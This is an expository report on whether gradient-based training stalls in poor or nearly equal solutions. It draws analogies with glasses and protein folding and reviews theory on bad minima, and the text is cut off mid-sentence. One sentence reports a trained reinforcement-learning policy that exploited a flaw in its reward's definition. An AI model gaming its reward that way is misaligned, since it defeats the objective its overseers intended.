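# Whether gradient-based training gets trapped in nearly equal poor solutions

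## What it would mean for training to be trapped

Gradient-based training is the standard method of fitting a neural network to data. It starts from random settings and changes them in many small steps, each of which should lower the network's error slightly. Every step depends only on the slope at the current settings, so training can in principle settle on a poor solution when a better one exists elsewhere. A trap is a region that training enters and does not leave within the available time, even though a better solution exists. Researchers use "stuck" for several such situations, and they do not always mean the same thing by "better".

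### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training examples. The loss over all possible settings of the weights forms a surface called the loss landscape, with one dimension for each weight. The gradient is the list of this surface's slopes, one per weight. Gradient descent takes a short step against the gradient, changing the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and the learning rate η scales the step.

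Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, which saves computation but adds noise. By analogy with the thermal motion of molecules, this noise has an effective temperature, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The exact relation depends on the local shape of the loss landscape, according to *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025).

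The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes that shape. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The surface bends upward along directions with positive eigenvalues, bends downward along those with negative eigenvalues, and is flat to second order along those with zero eigenvalues. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no small change of the weights lowers the loss, and a saddle point if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls because the gradient is nearly zero.

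### A landscape with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show most of this. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and it is trained to return 1 when the input is 1. The loss is L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) uses this case to introduce the landscapes of larger linear networks. The slope is (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. Both slopes are zero at the origin and everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

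At the origin the loss is 0.5. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers it to 0.490, while raising one to 0.1 and lowering the other to −0.1 increases it to 0.510. The origin is therefore a saddle, with Hessian eigenvalues of −1 and +1. On the curve ab = 1 the loss is zero, so the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) are equally good.

A run that starts close to the saddle has a plateau. From a = b = 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss starts at 0.4999 and is still 0.47 after 30 steps. It then falls to 0.34 after 40 steps, 0.08 after 50, and 0.002 after 60. At step 25, the run would have looked much like one stuck at a local minimum. (From a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, the weights shrink into the saddle and stay there, but any disturbance that breaks the exact symmetry lets them escape.) Larger models can repeat the pattern. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) includes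 a two-dimensional problem in which training from very small weights stays at the origin for a while, then jumps to a second saddle, a third, and finally the global minimum.

The points on the curve ab = 1 all have the same loss, but the curvature of the loss varies among them. It is zero along the curve and a² + b² across it, which is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. At η = 0.1 this limit is 20, so training cannot settle at (10, 0.1), even though that point is a perfect solution. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) starts from this threshold and studies what happens beyond it.

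### Two yardsticks for a poor solution

A solution can be judged by its training loss or by its agreement with the intended solution, the input-output rule that the designers want the network to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the intended solution with a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and on fresh data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically from them.

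Their smallest example is a network with three fully connected layers that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other places, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Shape is the intended rule only because people expect it to be, since nothing in the training pictures favours it over position or pixel count.

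That run succeeds by training loss but fails by the other measure. The reverse can also happen. Suppose 2 of every 100 training pictures are mislabelled. A network that has learned the intended rule, sorting strictly by shape, is marked wrong on those two, so its training loss stays higher than that of a network that has memorised the wrong labels.

Suppose instead that every label is right, but in 1 of every 100 pictures a star appears in a corner where moons usually appear. The location rule gets 1 per cent of the training set wrong and the shape rule gets none wrong, so the shape rule, which is the intended solution, has a slightly lower training loss. Once the network confidently sorts the other 99 per cent by location, nearly all the remaining slope towards the shape rule comes from the exceptions, and a random batch of 32 pictures contains no exceptions almost three times out of four.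 This case makes traps a practical concern because the two rules have nearly the same loss, only one of them is wanted, and the slope towards it from the other is faint.

### Four situations called "being stuck"

Training can be trapped in a minimum behind an energetic barrier, which is a rise in loss that every path from one solution to another must cross. Hofmann's simplest model has one weight x and the loss (x² − 1)²/4, with minima at x = −1 and x = 1 and a hump of height 0.25 between them. Adding 0.1x tilts the curve and makes the right-hand minimum worse, but to leave it, training would have to climb by about 0.16. Whether the minimum is a trap depends on the optimiser as well as on the loss surface. Gradient descent with small steps never makes the climb, but noise or long steps can carry the weight over. Hofmann calculates that on the untilted curve, trajectories can pass from one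 well to the other once the learning rate exceeds about 1.6.

A barrier between two solutions does not necessarily trap training in a poor one. In the two-weight landscape, every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is 0.5. But both endpoints have zero loss, so moving from one to the other would not reduce it.

**A plateau or saddle** slows training, even though the loss doesn't have to rise before it can fall. The extreme case is a "dead" unit. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. In Hofmann's model with one such unit, a step that takes the unit's weight below zero makes both the output and the gradient zero, so the loss stays at 0.5 permanently. When the model's two weights are equal, this becomes possible at the same learning rate of about 1.6.

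**Confinement by an entropic barrier.** At an entropic barrier, the loss does not rise along the way out, but the way is so narrow, or so sharply curved, that noisy training rarely takes it. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a particle in a valley of height V(x, y) = g(y)x²/2. The floor of the valley, x = 0, is level along y, but the walls are steeper, and the valley narrower, where g(y) is larger. Without noise, the particle could rest anywhere on the floor. At temperature T, it jitters from wall to wall with a mean squared spread of T/g(y), and each time it moves up a wall, the slope also pushes it slightly along y, towards the wider part of the valley. Averaged over many excursions, this push acts like an extra potential proportional to T ln g(y), which repels the particle from the narrow stretch even though the floor is level.

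The zero-loss curve of the two-weight example is a valley of this sort and is widest at (1, 1). Hofmann finds that persistent random errors in the target value drive the weights towards that point. Noise from random batches, however, vanishes wherever the network fits every example exactly, so an entropic barrier requires some noise that remains on the valley floor.

Training may **arrive at an unintended solution**, where the training loss is close to the best attainable but the network has learned a shortcut. The network may stay there because a barrier of either kind separates the shortcut from the intended solution, or because the slope between them is too slight to matter in the time available. If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, nothing in the loss favors moving to the intended one. Some networks leave the shortcut after a long delay, a phenomenon known as grokking.

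A flat loss curve does not show why the loss has stopped falling. As *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) points out, the weights may be in a flat region, oscillating around a local minimum or moving around a large obstacle. Other observations distinguish these cases better.

| Situation | Training loss | Local shape | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic barrier | Flat, above the best known | Slope near zero, no downward curvature | Every path tried towards a better solution climbs |
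| Plateau or saddle | Flat, above the best known | Slope near zero, often with some downward curvature | Loss falls with more steps, without a climb; a dead unit recovers only if someone resets it |
| Entropic barrier | Low at both solutions and on a path between them | Curvature rises along the path | Weights placed partway along the path drift back, faster with a higher learning rate or smaller batches |
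| Unintended solution | Near the best known | No particular shape | Accuracy collapses on examples where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree |

The first observation in the last column is the weakest, because nobody can try every path. Di Carlo and colleagues concede that the usual search methods favour some paths over others.

Varying the noise is another way to tell the two kinds of barrier apart. In the standard picture from statistical physics, the chance that a system at temperature T is found at the top of an energetic barrier of height ΔL contains the factor e^(−ΔL/T). If the barrier is ten times the temperature, doubling the temperature multiplies that chance by about 150. In the toy valley, the extra potential is itself proportional to T, so the temperature cancels out and the narrow stretch is equally improbable at any noise level. A hotter run still moves through the valley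 faster, but without the exponential gain it would have against a rise in loss. Real SGD noise is less uniform than the noise in this model, so the contrast can guide what to measure but may not hold in real training.

### Two senses of "degenerate"

Physicists call states degenerate when they have equal energy. Similarly, distinct solutions for a network are degenerate when they have equal loss, and near-degenerate when their losses are almost equal. Exact ties are common. In their review of the field, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard note in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) that reordering the neurons of a layer gives minima of exactly equal loss. A layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function.

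For the second yardstick, ties matter only between networks that differ in more than the order of their neurons. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from trained networks and moved the weights along directions of near-zero curvature, correcting the outputs after each step. On a memory task, they reached networks that still had accuracy above 99.9 per cent but stored the memories differently, and some of these were less robust to disturbances of their internal state. For agents trained by reward, the same procedure produced policies that earned a comparable reward in other ways, including one that exploited a flaw in the reward's definition.

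Mathematicians call a critical point "degenerate" if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. This report calls a minimum of that kind "singular" and uses "degenerate" in the physicists' sense, for minima with equal loss. The two properties are independent. The minima of (x² − 1)²/4 have equal loss and a curvature of 2 each, so they are degenerate but not singular. The minimum of x⁴ is singular but not degenerate, because there is no other minimum. Every point on the curve ab = 1 is both singular and degenerate.

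### The old worry about local minima

Researchers once feared that a large network's loss landscape would contain many local minima with losses far above the best, and that gradient descent would stop in whichever it reached first. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that intuition from two or three dimensions does not apply to these landscapes. At a minimum, the surface must bend upward in every direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, a critical point with 20 directions would be a minimum about once in a million cases, and networks have far more directions than that. The paper's argument rests instead on a calculation by the physicists Bray and Dean, who showed that on random surfaces the share of downward-curving directions at a critical point rises with the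 loss. On such surfaces, nearly all high-loss critical points are saddles, and the local minima are close to the global minimum in loss. Dauphin and colleagues found the same relation in small networks trained on reduced versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections. They concluded that plateaus around saddles slow training and give the illusion of a local minimum.

The measurement has since come into doubt. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that search methods like those used in 2014 often stop where the gradient is nonzero and lies along a direction without curvature. Such points produced a very similar relation between loss and downward curvature, so the earlier study may not have found critical points at all. This criticism does not affect the theoretical argument for random surfaces,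 but applying that argument to networks would then need other support. The argument also concerns only training loss. A network that sorts stars from moons by location has already reached a low loss, and the scarcity of minima with high loss has no bearing on whether it will ever learn shape.

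## Kinetic trapping in glasses and proteins, and the argument by analogy

Researchers have compared training with two physical systems that move toward low energy among an enormous number of possible states. A liquid cooled fast enough becomes a glass, which stays disordered although a crystal would have lower energy. A protein, a chain of amino acids, usually folds into the same compact shape. Both systems move toward lower energy while heat disturbs them at random, much as SGD lowers the loss using gradients with random errors. The comparison is useful because physicists know a good deal about why a glass gets stuck while a protein usually reaches its folded shape.

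### Frustration and the time to escape

Trapping in a glass begins with interactions that no arrangement can satisfy all at once. *Frustration in Biomolecules* (Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes, 2013) illustrates this with spins, tiny magnets that point up or down. Two neighbouring spins have energy −1 if they point in opposite directions and +1 if they point the same way. On a square, alternating ups and downs gives every neighbouring pair its lower energy. On a triangle, two spins can be opposite, but the third must match one of them. Physicists call this conflict frustration. It raises the triangle's lowest total energy to −1, from the −3 it would have if every pair could be opposite. Frustration also produces ties, since six of the triangle's eight arrangements have this lowest energy.

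In a spin glass, some pairs of spins have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed. This pattern is set at random when the material forms and does not change as the spins flip, which physicists call quenched disorder. A large spin glass has a huge number of states of nearly equal energy that differ from one another in most of their spins. Moving between two of these states requires flipping many spins, including some already in their best orientation relative to their neighbours, which raises the energy along the way.

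Random thermal motion occasionally supplies the energy to cross such a barrier. The average wait is roughly t₀e^(ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T the temperature, k a constant that converts temperature into energy, and t₀ the time between attempts. If there is one attempt per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) and the barrier is ten times the thermal energy kT at 300 kelvin, the average wait is e¹⁰ picoseconds, or about 22 nanoseconds. Halving the temperature to 150 kelvin makes the same barrier 20 times the thermal energy, and the wait becomes e²⁰ picoseconds, or about half a millisecond, which is 22,000 times longer.

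On a rough landscape, the wait grows even faster as the system cools. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues explain in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* that a cooler system sits in deeper states, so it has a higher barrier to cross and less thermal energy to cross it with. They estimate the exponent as (ΔE/kT)², where ΔE is now the typical size of the random variations in energy. Halving the temperature therefore quadruples the exponent instead of doubling it.

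### The p-spin model, which stalls without facing a barrier at each step

Barriers only partly explain why glasses relax slowly. The spherical p-spin model has shaped physicists' ideas on the subject more than any other model. Its N spins can take any values whose squares add up to N, and its energy contains a random coupling for every group of p spins. For p = 3 the energy is E = −Σ J_ijk σ_i σ_j σ_k, where the σ's are the spins and the J's are the couplings, drawn once and then fixed.

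Cugliandolo and Kurchan's *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model* (1993) solves the motion of this model after a quench, for an infinite number of spins and for times that are long but do not grow with that number. The energy drops quickly at first, then ever more slowly, and approaches a level called the threshold energy, although states with lower energy exist.

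The system slows down as it approaches the threshold because it has fewer and fewer downhill directions to follow. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019) give formulas for the landscape's curvature at its critical points in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*. For p = 3, the Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point with energy E per spin fill a band from 3|E| − 3.46 to 3|E| + 3.46. About 23 per cent of the directions bend downward at E = −0.5, but only 3 per cent do at E = −1. At the threshold, E = −1.155, the bottom of the band touches zero and none do. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) stress in *Comparing Dynamics* that the slowing involves no barrier crossing.

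Nearly all critical points below the threshold are minima, and the barriers between them grow with the number of spins, N. Because of these barriers, the time needed to reach lower energies grows exponentially with N, so the threshold traps any large system. The lowest states of the p = 3 model have an energy of about −1.172 per spin, only 1.5 per cent below the threshold, though the total difference grows in proportion to N.

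In this "pure" model, a quench from any temperature above the one at which the model's motion freezes ends at the same threshold. Folena and colleagues found that this depends on the model having only one kind of coupling, though physicists had long thought it typical. They added four-spin couplings to the three-spin ones and solved the equations of motion numerically for quenches to zero temperature. In quenches from temperatures of about 1 or higher, the energy approached the threshold, which is −1.69 in the mixed model. In quenches from just above the freezing temperature of 0.805, the energy fell below the threshold and the spins stayed correlated with their starting arrangement.

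The stalling level therefore depends on where the descent begins, even without thermal noise to carry the system over barriers. An approximate calculation puts the onset of this dependence at a temperature of 0.91. The numerical solutions cover too short a time to show whether the change is sharp or gradual, and there is still no exact description of the final states. The finding suggests that training from a well-chosen starting point could lead to a better solution than training from random weights, a connection Folena and colleagues also draw.

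### Levinthal's paradox and the folding funnel

Proteins also have too many possible shapes to try one by one, yet they find their working shape, the native state, fast enough for a living cell. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal illustrated the size of the search with a calculation that Bryngelson and colleagues repeat. If each of 100 amino acids has only two possible positions, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible shapes. At one picosecond per shape, trying them all would take about 10¹⁸ seconds, or more than ten billion years.

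The calculation assumes a landscape like a flat golf course with a single hole, where no shape indicates which changes lead towards the hole. Suppose instead that each amino acid lowers the energy by one unit when it is in its correct position, regardless of where the others are. A search that changes one position at a time and keeps each change that lowers the energy then needs at most 100 trials. A landscape with an overall slope like this towards one state is called a funnel.

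Real chains lie between the golf course and the perfect funnel. Some amino acids have lower energy when buried away from water and others when exposed to it, but they are linked, so burying one pulls its neighbours in too. Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate this with chains of 27 units of two types, folded into a cube with 28 contacts between units. Each contact has an energy of −3 (strong) if the units are of the same type and −1 (weak) if they differ. One sequence can make all 28 contacts strong, for an energy of −84, and most states with slightly higher energy share 18 to 26 of its contacts. Another sequence has four weak contacts even in its lowest-energy state, at −76, and a competing state at −72 shares only 9 contacts with it. A chain trapped in the competing state has to unfold almost completely before it can refold into the lowest-energy one.

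In *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein*, Miller and Wales removed the frustration from a model protein and compared the landscapes before and after. They mapped 500 low-lying minima of the 46-bead chain and 636 passes connecting them. Only 67 of the minima were connected to the lowest one by a sequence of successively lower minima. High barriers separated several low-energy shapes. Miller and Wales then deleted every attraction between beads that do not touch in the lowest-energy shape. The deep rival minima disappeared and the landscape became a funnel, with a nearly identical shape close to the bottom.

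That repair requires knowing the native shape in advance, because it determines which attractions to keep. In nature, evolution made that selection. Experiments on random amino-acid sequences show that most do not fold reliably to a single structure, and Bryngelson and colleagues conclude that proteins are a small, selected fraction of all possible chains. So fast protein folding is not evidence that an arbitrary landscape of the same size would have a funnel.

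Some theorists doubt that proteins need a funnelled energy landscape. *Reliable protein folding on non-funneled energy landscapes* (2008) presents a theory in which a chain can fold reliably without one, and can even end up reliably in a local minimum that is not the lowest. If that is right, a process that reaches the same result every time may still be trapped. By analogy, training runs that all agree with one another may be trapped too.

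### Slope against roughness in the random energy model

For an idealised chain, the random energy model gives an exact answer to how steep a funnel must be compared with its bumps. It assigns every shape except the native one an energy drawn independently from a normal distribution. Energies below are measured from the mean of that distribution, and temperature is in units of energy, so k = 1.

Suppose the chain has e^S compact shapes, where S is the entropy, and their energies have standard deviation Δ. The expected number of shapes with energy near −E is about e^(S − E²/2Δ²). This number falls to one at E_g = Δ√(2S), so the lowest-energy random shape has an energy of about −E_g.

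At temperature T, the chain spends its time in random states with energies near −Δ²/T, and there are about e^(S − Δ²/2T²) of them. As the chain cools, their number falls and reaches one at the glass temperature T_g = Δ/√(2S). Below this temperature, the chain is frozen into one or a few random states.

Now let the native state be a times as deep as the deepest random state, with energy −aE_g. It takes over from the random states at the folding temperature T_f, where the two have equal free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy). This condition is

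aE_g = Δ²/(2T_f) + T_f S.

Writing r for T_f/T_g and substituting the expressions for E_g and T_g reduces it to a = (r + 1/r)/2, which gives

T_f/T_g = a + √(a² − 1).

If the native state is no deeper than its best random rival, a is 1 and the two temperatures are equal, so the native state becomes favoured only when the chain can no longer move. The ratio of the temperatures rises to 1.56 when a is 1.1 and to 2 when a is 1.25. A modestly deeper native state is therefore favoured over a wide range of temperatures at which the chain can still move.

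Estimates for proteins fall in this range. Ferreiro and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.6 for typical helical proteins, a figure they call crude. This ratio corresponds to a native state 11 per cent deeper than the best competing structure. Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes, in *Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels*, use a ratio of about 2 for a protein-like chain of 27 units.

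The formula also makes "slope against roughness" precise. Suppose a chain of N amino acids gains energy g per amino acid on its way to the native state, so its total slope is gN. If each amino acid contributes random variation σ and entropy s, then Δ = σ√N and S = sN, and the depth ratio becomes a = g/(σ√(2s)), which does not depend on the chain's length. Entropy matters because a larger number of random states is likely to include a deeper one. Ferreiro and colleagues put s at about 0.6 for compact, partly folded chains, so the slope per amino acid must exceed about 1.1 times the roughness per amino acid.

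The waiting times differ greatly even for a short chain. With 60 amino acids, S is 36. If T_f is twice T_g, a chain at the folding temperature takes about e¹⁸, or 66 million, elementary moves to leave a typical random state. If T_f equals T_g, it takes e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, moves, as many as a blind search through all the compact shapes.

Treating the energies as independent is a simplification, since similar shapes share most of their contacts and so have similar energies. Plotkin and colleagues add these correlations to the model, and according to Ferreiro and colleagues, the T_f/T_g criterion still holds fairly well when the correlations are included.

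### Mapping a physical system onto a training run

Baity-Jesi and colleagues set out most of the correspondence with glasses. The row for the native state carries it over to proteins.

| Glass or protein | Training | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Training loss | Designers also care which rule the network has learned |
| Positions of the spins or atoms | Weights | Many settings of the weights compute the same function |
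| Quenched disorder (random couplings) | Training examples | Real data have structure |
| Temperature | Learning rate divided by batch size | SGD noise varies with place and direction |
| Quench from a high temperature | Training from random weights | Some training starts from an already trained network |
| Native state | Intended solution | Nothing guarantees that it has the lowest loss |

The entry for temperature comes from comparing the noise in training with thermal noise. Suppose the gradients of single examples vary around their average with variance C. The average over a random batch of B examples then has variance C/B, and one step with learning rate η adds a random change of variance η²C/B to each weight. Time on the landscape is the number of steps multiplied by η, so one unit of time contains 1/η steps, and the random changes add up to a variance of ηC/B. In a physical system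 at temperature T, the variance added per unit of time is 2T, in units where k and the friction are 1. Equating the two gives an effective temperature of ηC/(2B). Doubling the learning rate therefore has the same effect as halving the batch size, as long as C stays the same and the steps are small.

But C changes with the weights. Take the network from the previous section with two weights, a and b, whose output is ab when the input is 1. Suppose half of its training examples have a target of 0.9 and the other half 1.1. The average loss is lowest along the curve ab = 1, where the gradient of a single example is 0.1 × (b, a) or its exact opposite. Both gradients are perpendicular to the curve, so the noise has no component along the curve. A heat bath would push the weights equally along and across it. The strength of the noise also varies along the curve. Its total variance is 0.01(a² + b²),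 which is 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1), fifty times larger.

No single temperature describes noise like this, so the escape formula e^(ΔE/kT) cannot be applied to SGD by using the height of a loss barrier as ΔE. Where the network fits every example, the batch noise vanishes and the temperature is effectively zero, but it is positive on the slopes above.

The analogy is also weak on disorder. The couplings of the p-spin model are independent random numbers, so its low-energy states have no meaning beyond their energy. Training data, by contrast, contain regularities, and learning consists of finding them. The pictures of stars and moons in the previous section had two regularities, shape and position, and each could guide gradient descent. The p-spin model has no counterpart to either. Physicists have added a regularity to the model by planting a signal among the random couplings,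 and the resulting models behave differently.

### Spin glasses and the claim that most minima are nearly equal

In the best-known use of the analogy, Choromanska and colleagues (2015) mapped the loss of a multilayer network onto the energy of a spherical spin glass. According to the summary in *Doing the impossible* (Hodas and Stinis, 2018), the number of local minima grows exponentially with the size of the network, and most of these minima perform about equally well on test examples, so training would not need to find the best one.

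The mapping starts by writing a network's output as a sum over paths. Each path leads from an input value through one unit per layer to the output, and contributes the input value multiplied by all the weights along it. With ReLUs, a path counts only if every unit on it is switched on. This sum resembles the p-spin energy, with a product of weights in place of a product of spins. The two are identical only if the coefficients of the products are independent random numbers and whether a path is switched on does not depend on the input.

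Neither condition holds in a real network. Every path that starts at the same pixel carries the same input value, and when a unit is off, so are all the paths through it. The input determines which units are on, which allows the network to respond differently to different pictures. The theorem therefore applies only to a spin glass, and its extension to networks is a conjecture. Choromanska and her co-authors later acknowledged that some of their assumptions were unrealistic, as did other theorists.

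Direct counts exist for very small networks. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Energy landscapes for machine learning*, used software written for molecules to search for the minima of networks with one hidden layer. The task was to predict which of four arrangements a cluster of three atoms would settle into. They found 162 local minima with three hidden units, 2,559 with four, 4,752 with five and 19,045 with six. Networks at low-lying minima misclassified nearly the same test examples as the network at the lowest minimum. Networks at higher minima differed from it more, and on between 20 and 40 per cent of the test examples exactly one of the two networks was wrong.

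These counts agree with the spin-glass picture that the number of minima grows rapidly and that the low ones are similar. They also show that clearly worse minima exist, at least in networks with 28 to 52 weights. Ballard and colleagues did not train with SGD, so the counts do not measure how often SGD would stop in one of the worse minima.

Even if most minima of a large network have nearly equal loss, the network may have learned different rules in different minima. Similarly, the low-energy states of a spin glass have nearly equal energy but differ in most of their spins.

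### The argument for funnels in neural networks

Hodas and Stinis compare network training to protein folding. They start from a version of Levinthal's paradox, in which a network with billions of weights has far too many possible settings to search, yet learns from a reasonable amount of data. A protein can fold without searching every configuration because contacts that form early restrict what can form later, so the chain moves towards its native state in relatively few large steps. Hodas and Stinis propose that the layers of a network restrict one another in a similar way. They think the large number of equivalent minima makes it more plausible that each has a funnel around it.

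Hodas and Stinis trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and measured the mutual information between the first and last hidden layers, which is how much the activity of one layer reveals about the activity of the other. In plain networks, mutual information rose during training. In networks with a direct connection from the first hidden layer to the output stage, it started high and then fell, and these networks were largely trained after a single pass through the data. Error fell fastest while mutual information was high. Hodas and Stinis infer that closely linked layers confine the weights to a much smaller space, which makes the search feasible.

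This is evidence that a direct connection speeds up training, but only indirect evidence of a funnel. A funnel is defined by the relation between how the loss changes with distance from a solution and how high the bumps on the way are. Mutual information measures neither, because it describes the activity inside a network at one setting of the weights. Miller and Wales tested their model protein more directly by plotting the energy of each minimum against the length of the path from it to the lowest one. Energy rose with path length in the repaired chain but was hardly related to it in the frustrated chain. Hodas and Stinis report no such plot for a network. They also used all 60,000 training images in each training step, so there was no batch noise and they did not test whether noise helps a network out of traps.

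Showing that the loss landscape is a funnel would not show which solution training reaches, either. A protein's energy landscape slopes towards the native state because evolution selected sequences that fold that way, but a loss function slopes towards whatever reduces error on the training data. A network learning to tell stars from moons could therefore have a steep funnel towards the location rule.

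### How far the analogy can carry

The comparison with physics is most useful as a source of experiments. Besides varying the noise, researchers can start runs from different places to see whether they stall at different losses, and check whether a stalled network has no downhill directions left or only shallow ones. Physicists have also measured whether networks show aging, as glasses do, and some researchers describe grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass.

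The analogy with glasses and proteins cannot show in advance which way these experiments will turn out. Both have rough, high-dimensional landscapes with more states than they could ever visit, but a system with such a landscape may either freeze or quickly reach its target state. In the random energy model, the outcome depends on whether the target is a few per cent deeper than its best rival. In the p-spin model, adding one more kind of coupling changes whether a quench retains any memory of its starting point. Physicists can write either model on a single line, and a trained network differs from both by much more than these small changes.

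## What theory proves about bad minima

A bad minimum, which many papers call "spurious", is a local minimum whose loss is higher than the lowest the network can attain. For some networks, theorists can prove whether one exists, which analogies with glasses cannot establish. Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a very simple network, so nobody expects a proof that gradient descent succeeds quickly on every network and data set. Each positive result therefore depends on conditions that limit how far it applies to networks in use.

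### Linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no ReLUs or other nonlinear steps in between. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss landscape is not convex because the weights multiply one another. The network with loss (ab − 1)²/2 is the smallest example.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with squared loss every local minimum of a linear network is global, whatever its depth and layer widths. Let X hold the inputs and Y the targets. The proof assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the output has no more dimensions than the input, and that a third matrix built from these two has distinct eigenvalues. Ordinary data sets easily meet these conditions.

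*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a shorter proof, showing that every local minimum of a deep linear network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow one, so stacking linear layers adds no bad minima. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every convex, differentiable loss if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or output layer. If the loss is convex but not differentiable, bad minima can appear.

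Depth makes the saddles worse. With one hidden layer, the loss curves downward in some direction at every saddle, but with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no such direction. Adding a third weight to the small example gives the loss (abc − 1)²/2, whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin. Raising all three weights from zero to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 only to 0.499, compared with 0.490 in the two-weight network. Kawaguchi's theorem does not limit how long training can take to leave such a saddle.

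Kawaguchi also gives a version for ReLU networks, but it keeps the spin-glass mapping's unrealistic assumption that paths switch on at random, independently of the input. Averaging over this random switching makes the network linear again, so we can conclude little from it about real ReLU networks.

### Wide networks with connected low-loss regions

For nonlinear networks, researchers often study the set of all weight settings with loss at or below some level λ. Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, start from the fact that if this set is in one piece at every level, there are no strict bad minima. Hofmann's tilted double well illustrates why, since its right-hand minimum has a loss of about 0.10 and the hump about 0.26, so the settings with loss below 0.15 form two separate intervals, one around each minimum.

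The converse is false, since the untilted well also has separate intervals but both its minima are equally good. The criterion is also weaker when the loss is constant over a region. Connectedness then guarantees a way down from some point on the region's edge, but training may not be near that point.

ReLU networks can fail the criterion. Freeman and Bruna describe a network with two neurons whose inputs come in two tight clusters, with each neuron handling one cluster. Swapping the neurons gives an equally good network. The loss is almost zero in both arrangements, but every path between them passes through a point where the neurons' weight vectors lie along the same line, and the loss there is at least 0.5.

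Their main theorem shows that width lowers such barriers in networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large output weights. Any two settings of the weights with loss at most λ are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a number ε, which shrinks as the layer widens. In a wide layer, some neurons have nearly the same input weights, so a smaller group can replace the whole layer with little increase in loss. The remaining neurons can then be used to build part of the other network. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, gradually shifting those weights from one group to the other never raises the loss above the larger of its starting and ending values. The theorem doesn't rule out barriers and bad minima at losses below ε, and ε depends on how hard the task is.

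These exceptions disappear with enough neurons. Suppose a layer has as many neurons as there are training examples, N, and let F be the N × N matrix of the neurons' activities on those examples. If F is invertible, then for any targets y, some output weights v satisfy Fv = y. Because the loss is convex in v, moving straight towards those weights lowers it all the way to zero.

*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) proves that, for N training examples, N + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer are enough to connect every low-loss region of a deep network, if later layers get steadily narrower and the activation function and loss meet certain conditions. In a network with one hidden layer, N neurons can be too few. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, the theorem requires 60,001 neurons and about 47 million weights in the first layer alone.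 Practical networks learn from millions of examples without having millions of neurons in a layer, so the theorem does not cover them. Low-loss paths between trained networks, known as mode connectivity, have been found in much narrower networks.

### Why an extra neuron can remove a minimum

A much smaller increase in width can turn a minimum into a saddle. For example, suppose a neuron squares its weighted input and is trained to return x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. Its lowest mean squared error is 2.67, which it reaches by fitting only one direction, such as with weights (1.155, 0). No small change to those two weights reduces the error.

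Two copies of the neuron, each with weights (0.816, 0), can replace it without changing the output. Moving them to (0.816, 0.1) and (0.816, −0.1) adds 0.02x₂² to the output, because the terms in x₁x₂ cancel, and the error falls to 2.56. If the copies keep moving apart, to (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), the error reaches zero.

The same cancellation works for other smooth activation functions σ. Let a neuron with input weights w and output weight a sit at a minimum, and split it into two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The network's output is unchanged for every γ, so the minimum becomes a whole line of critical points. Next, move the first copy's input weights by u and the second's by −γu/(1 − γ). The effects proportional to u cancel, and the loss changes by about

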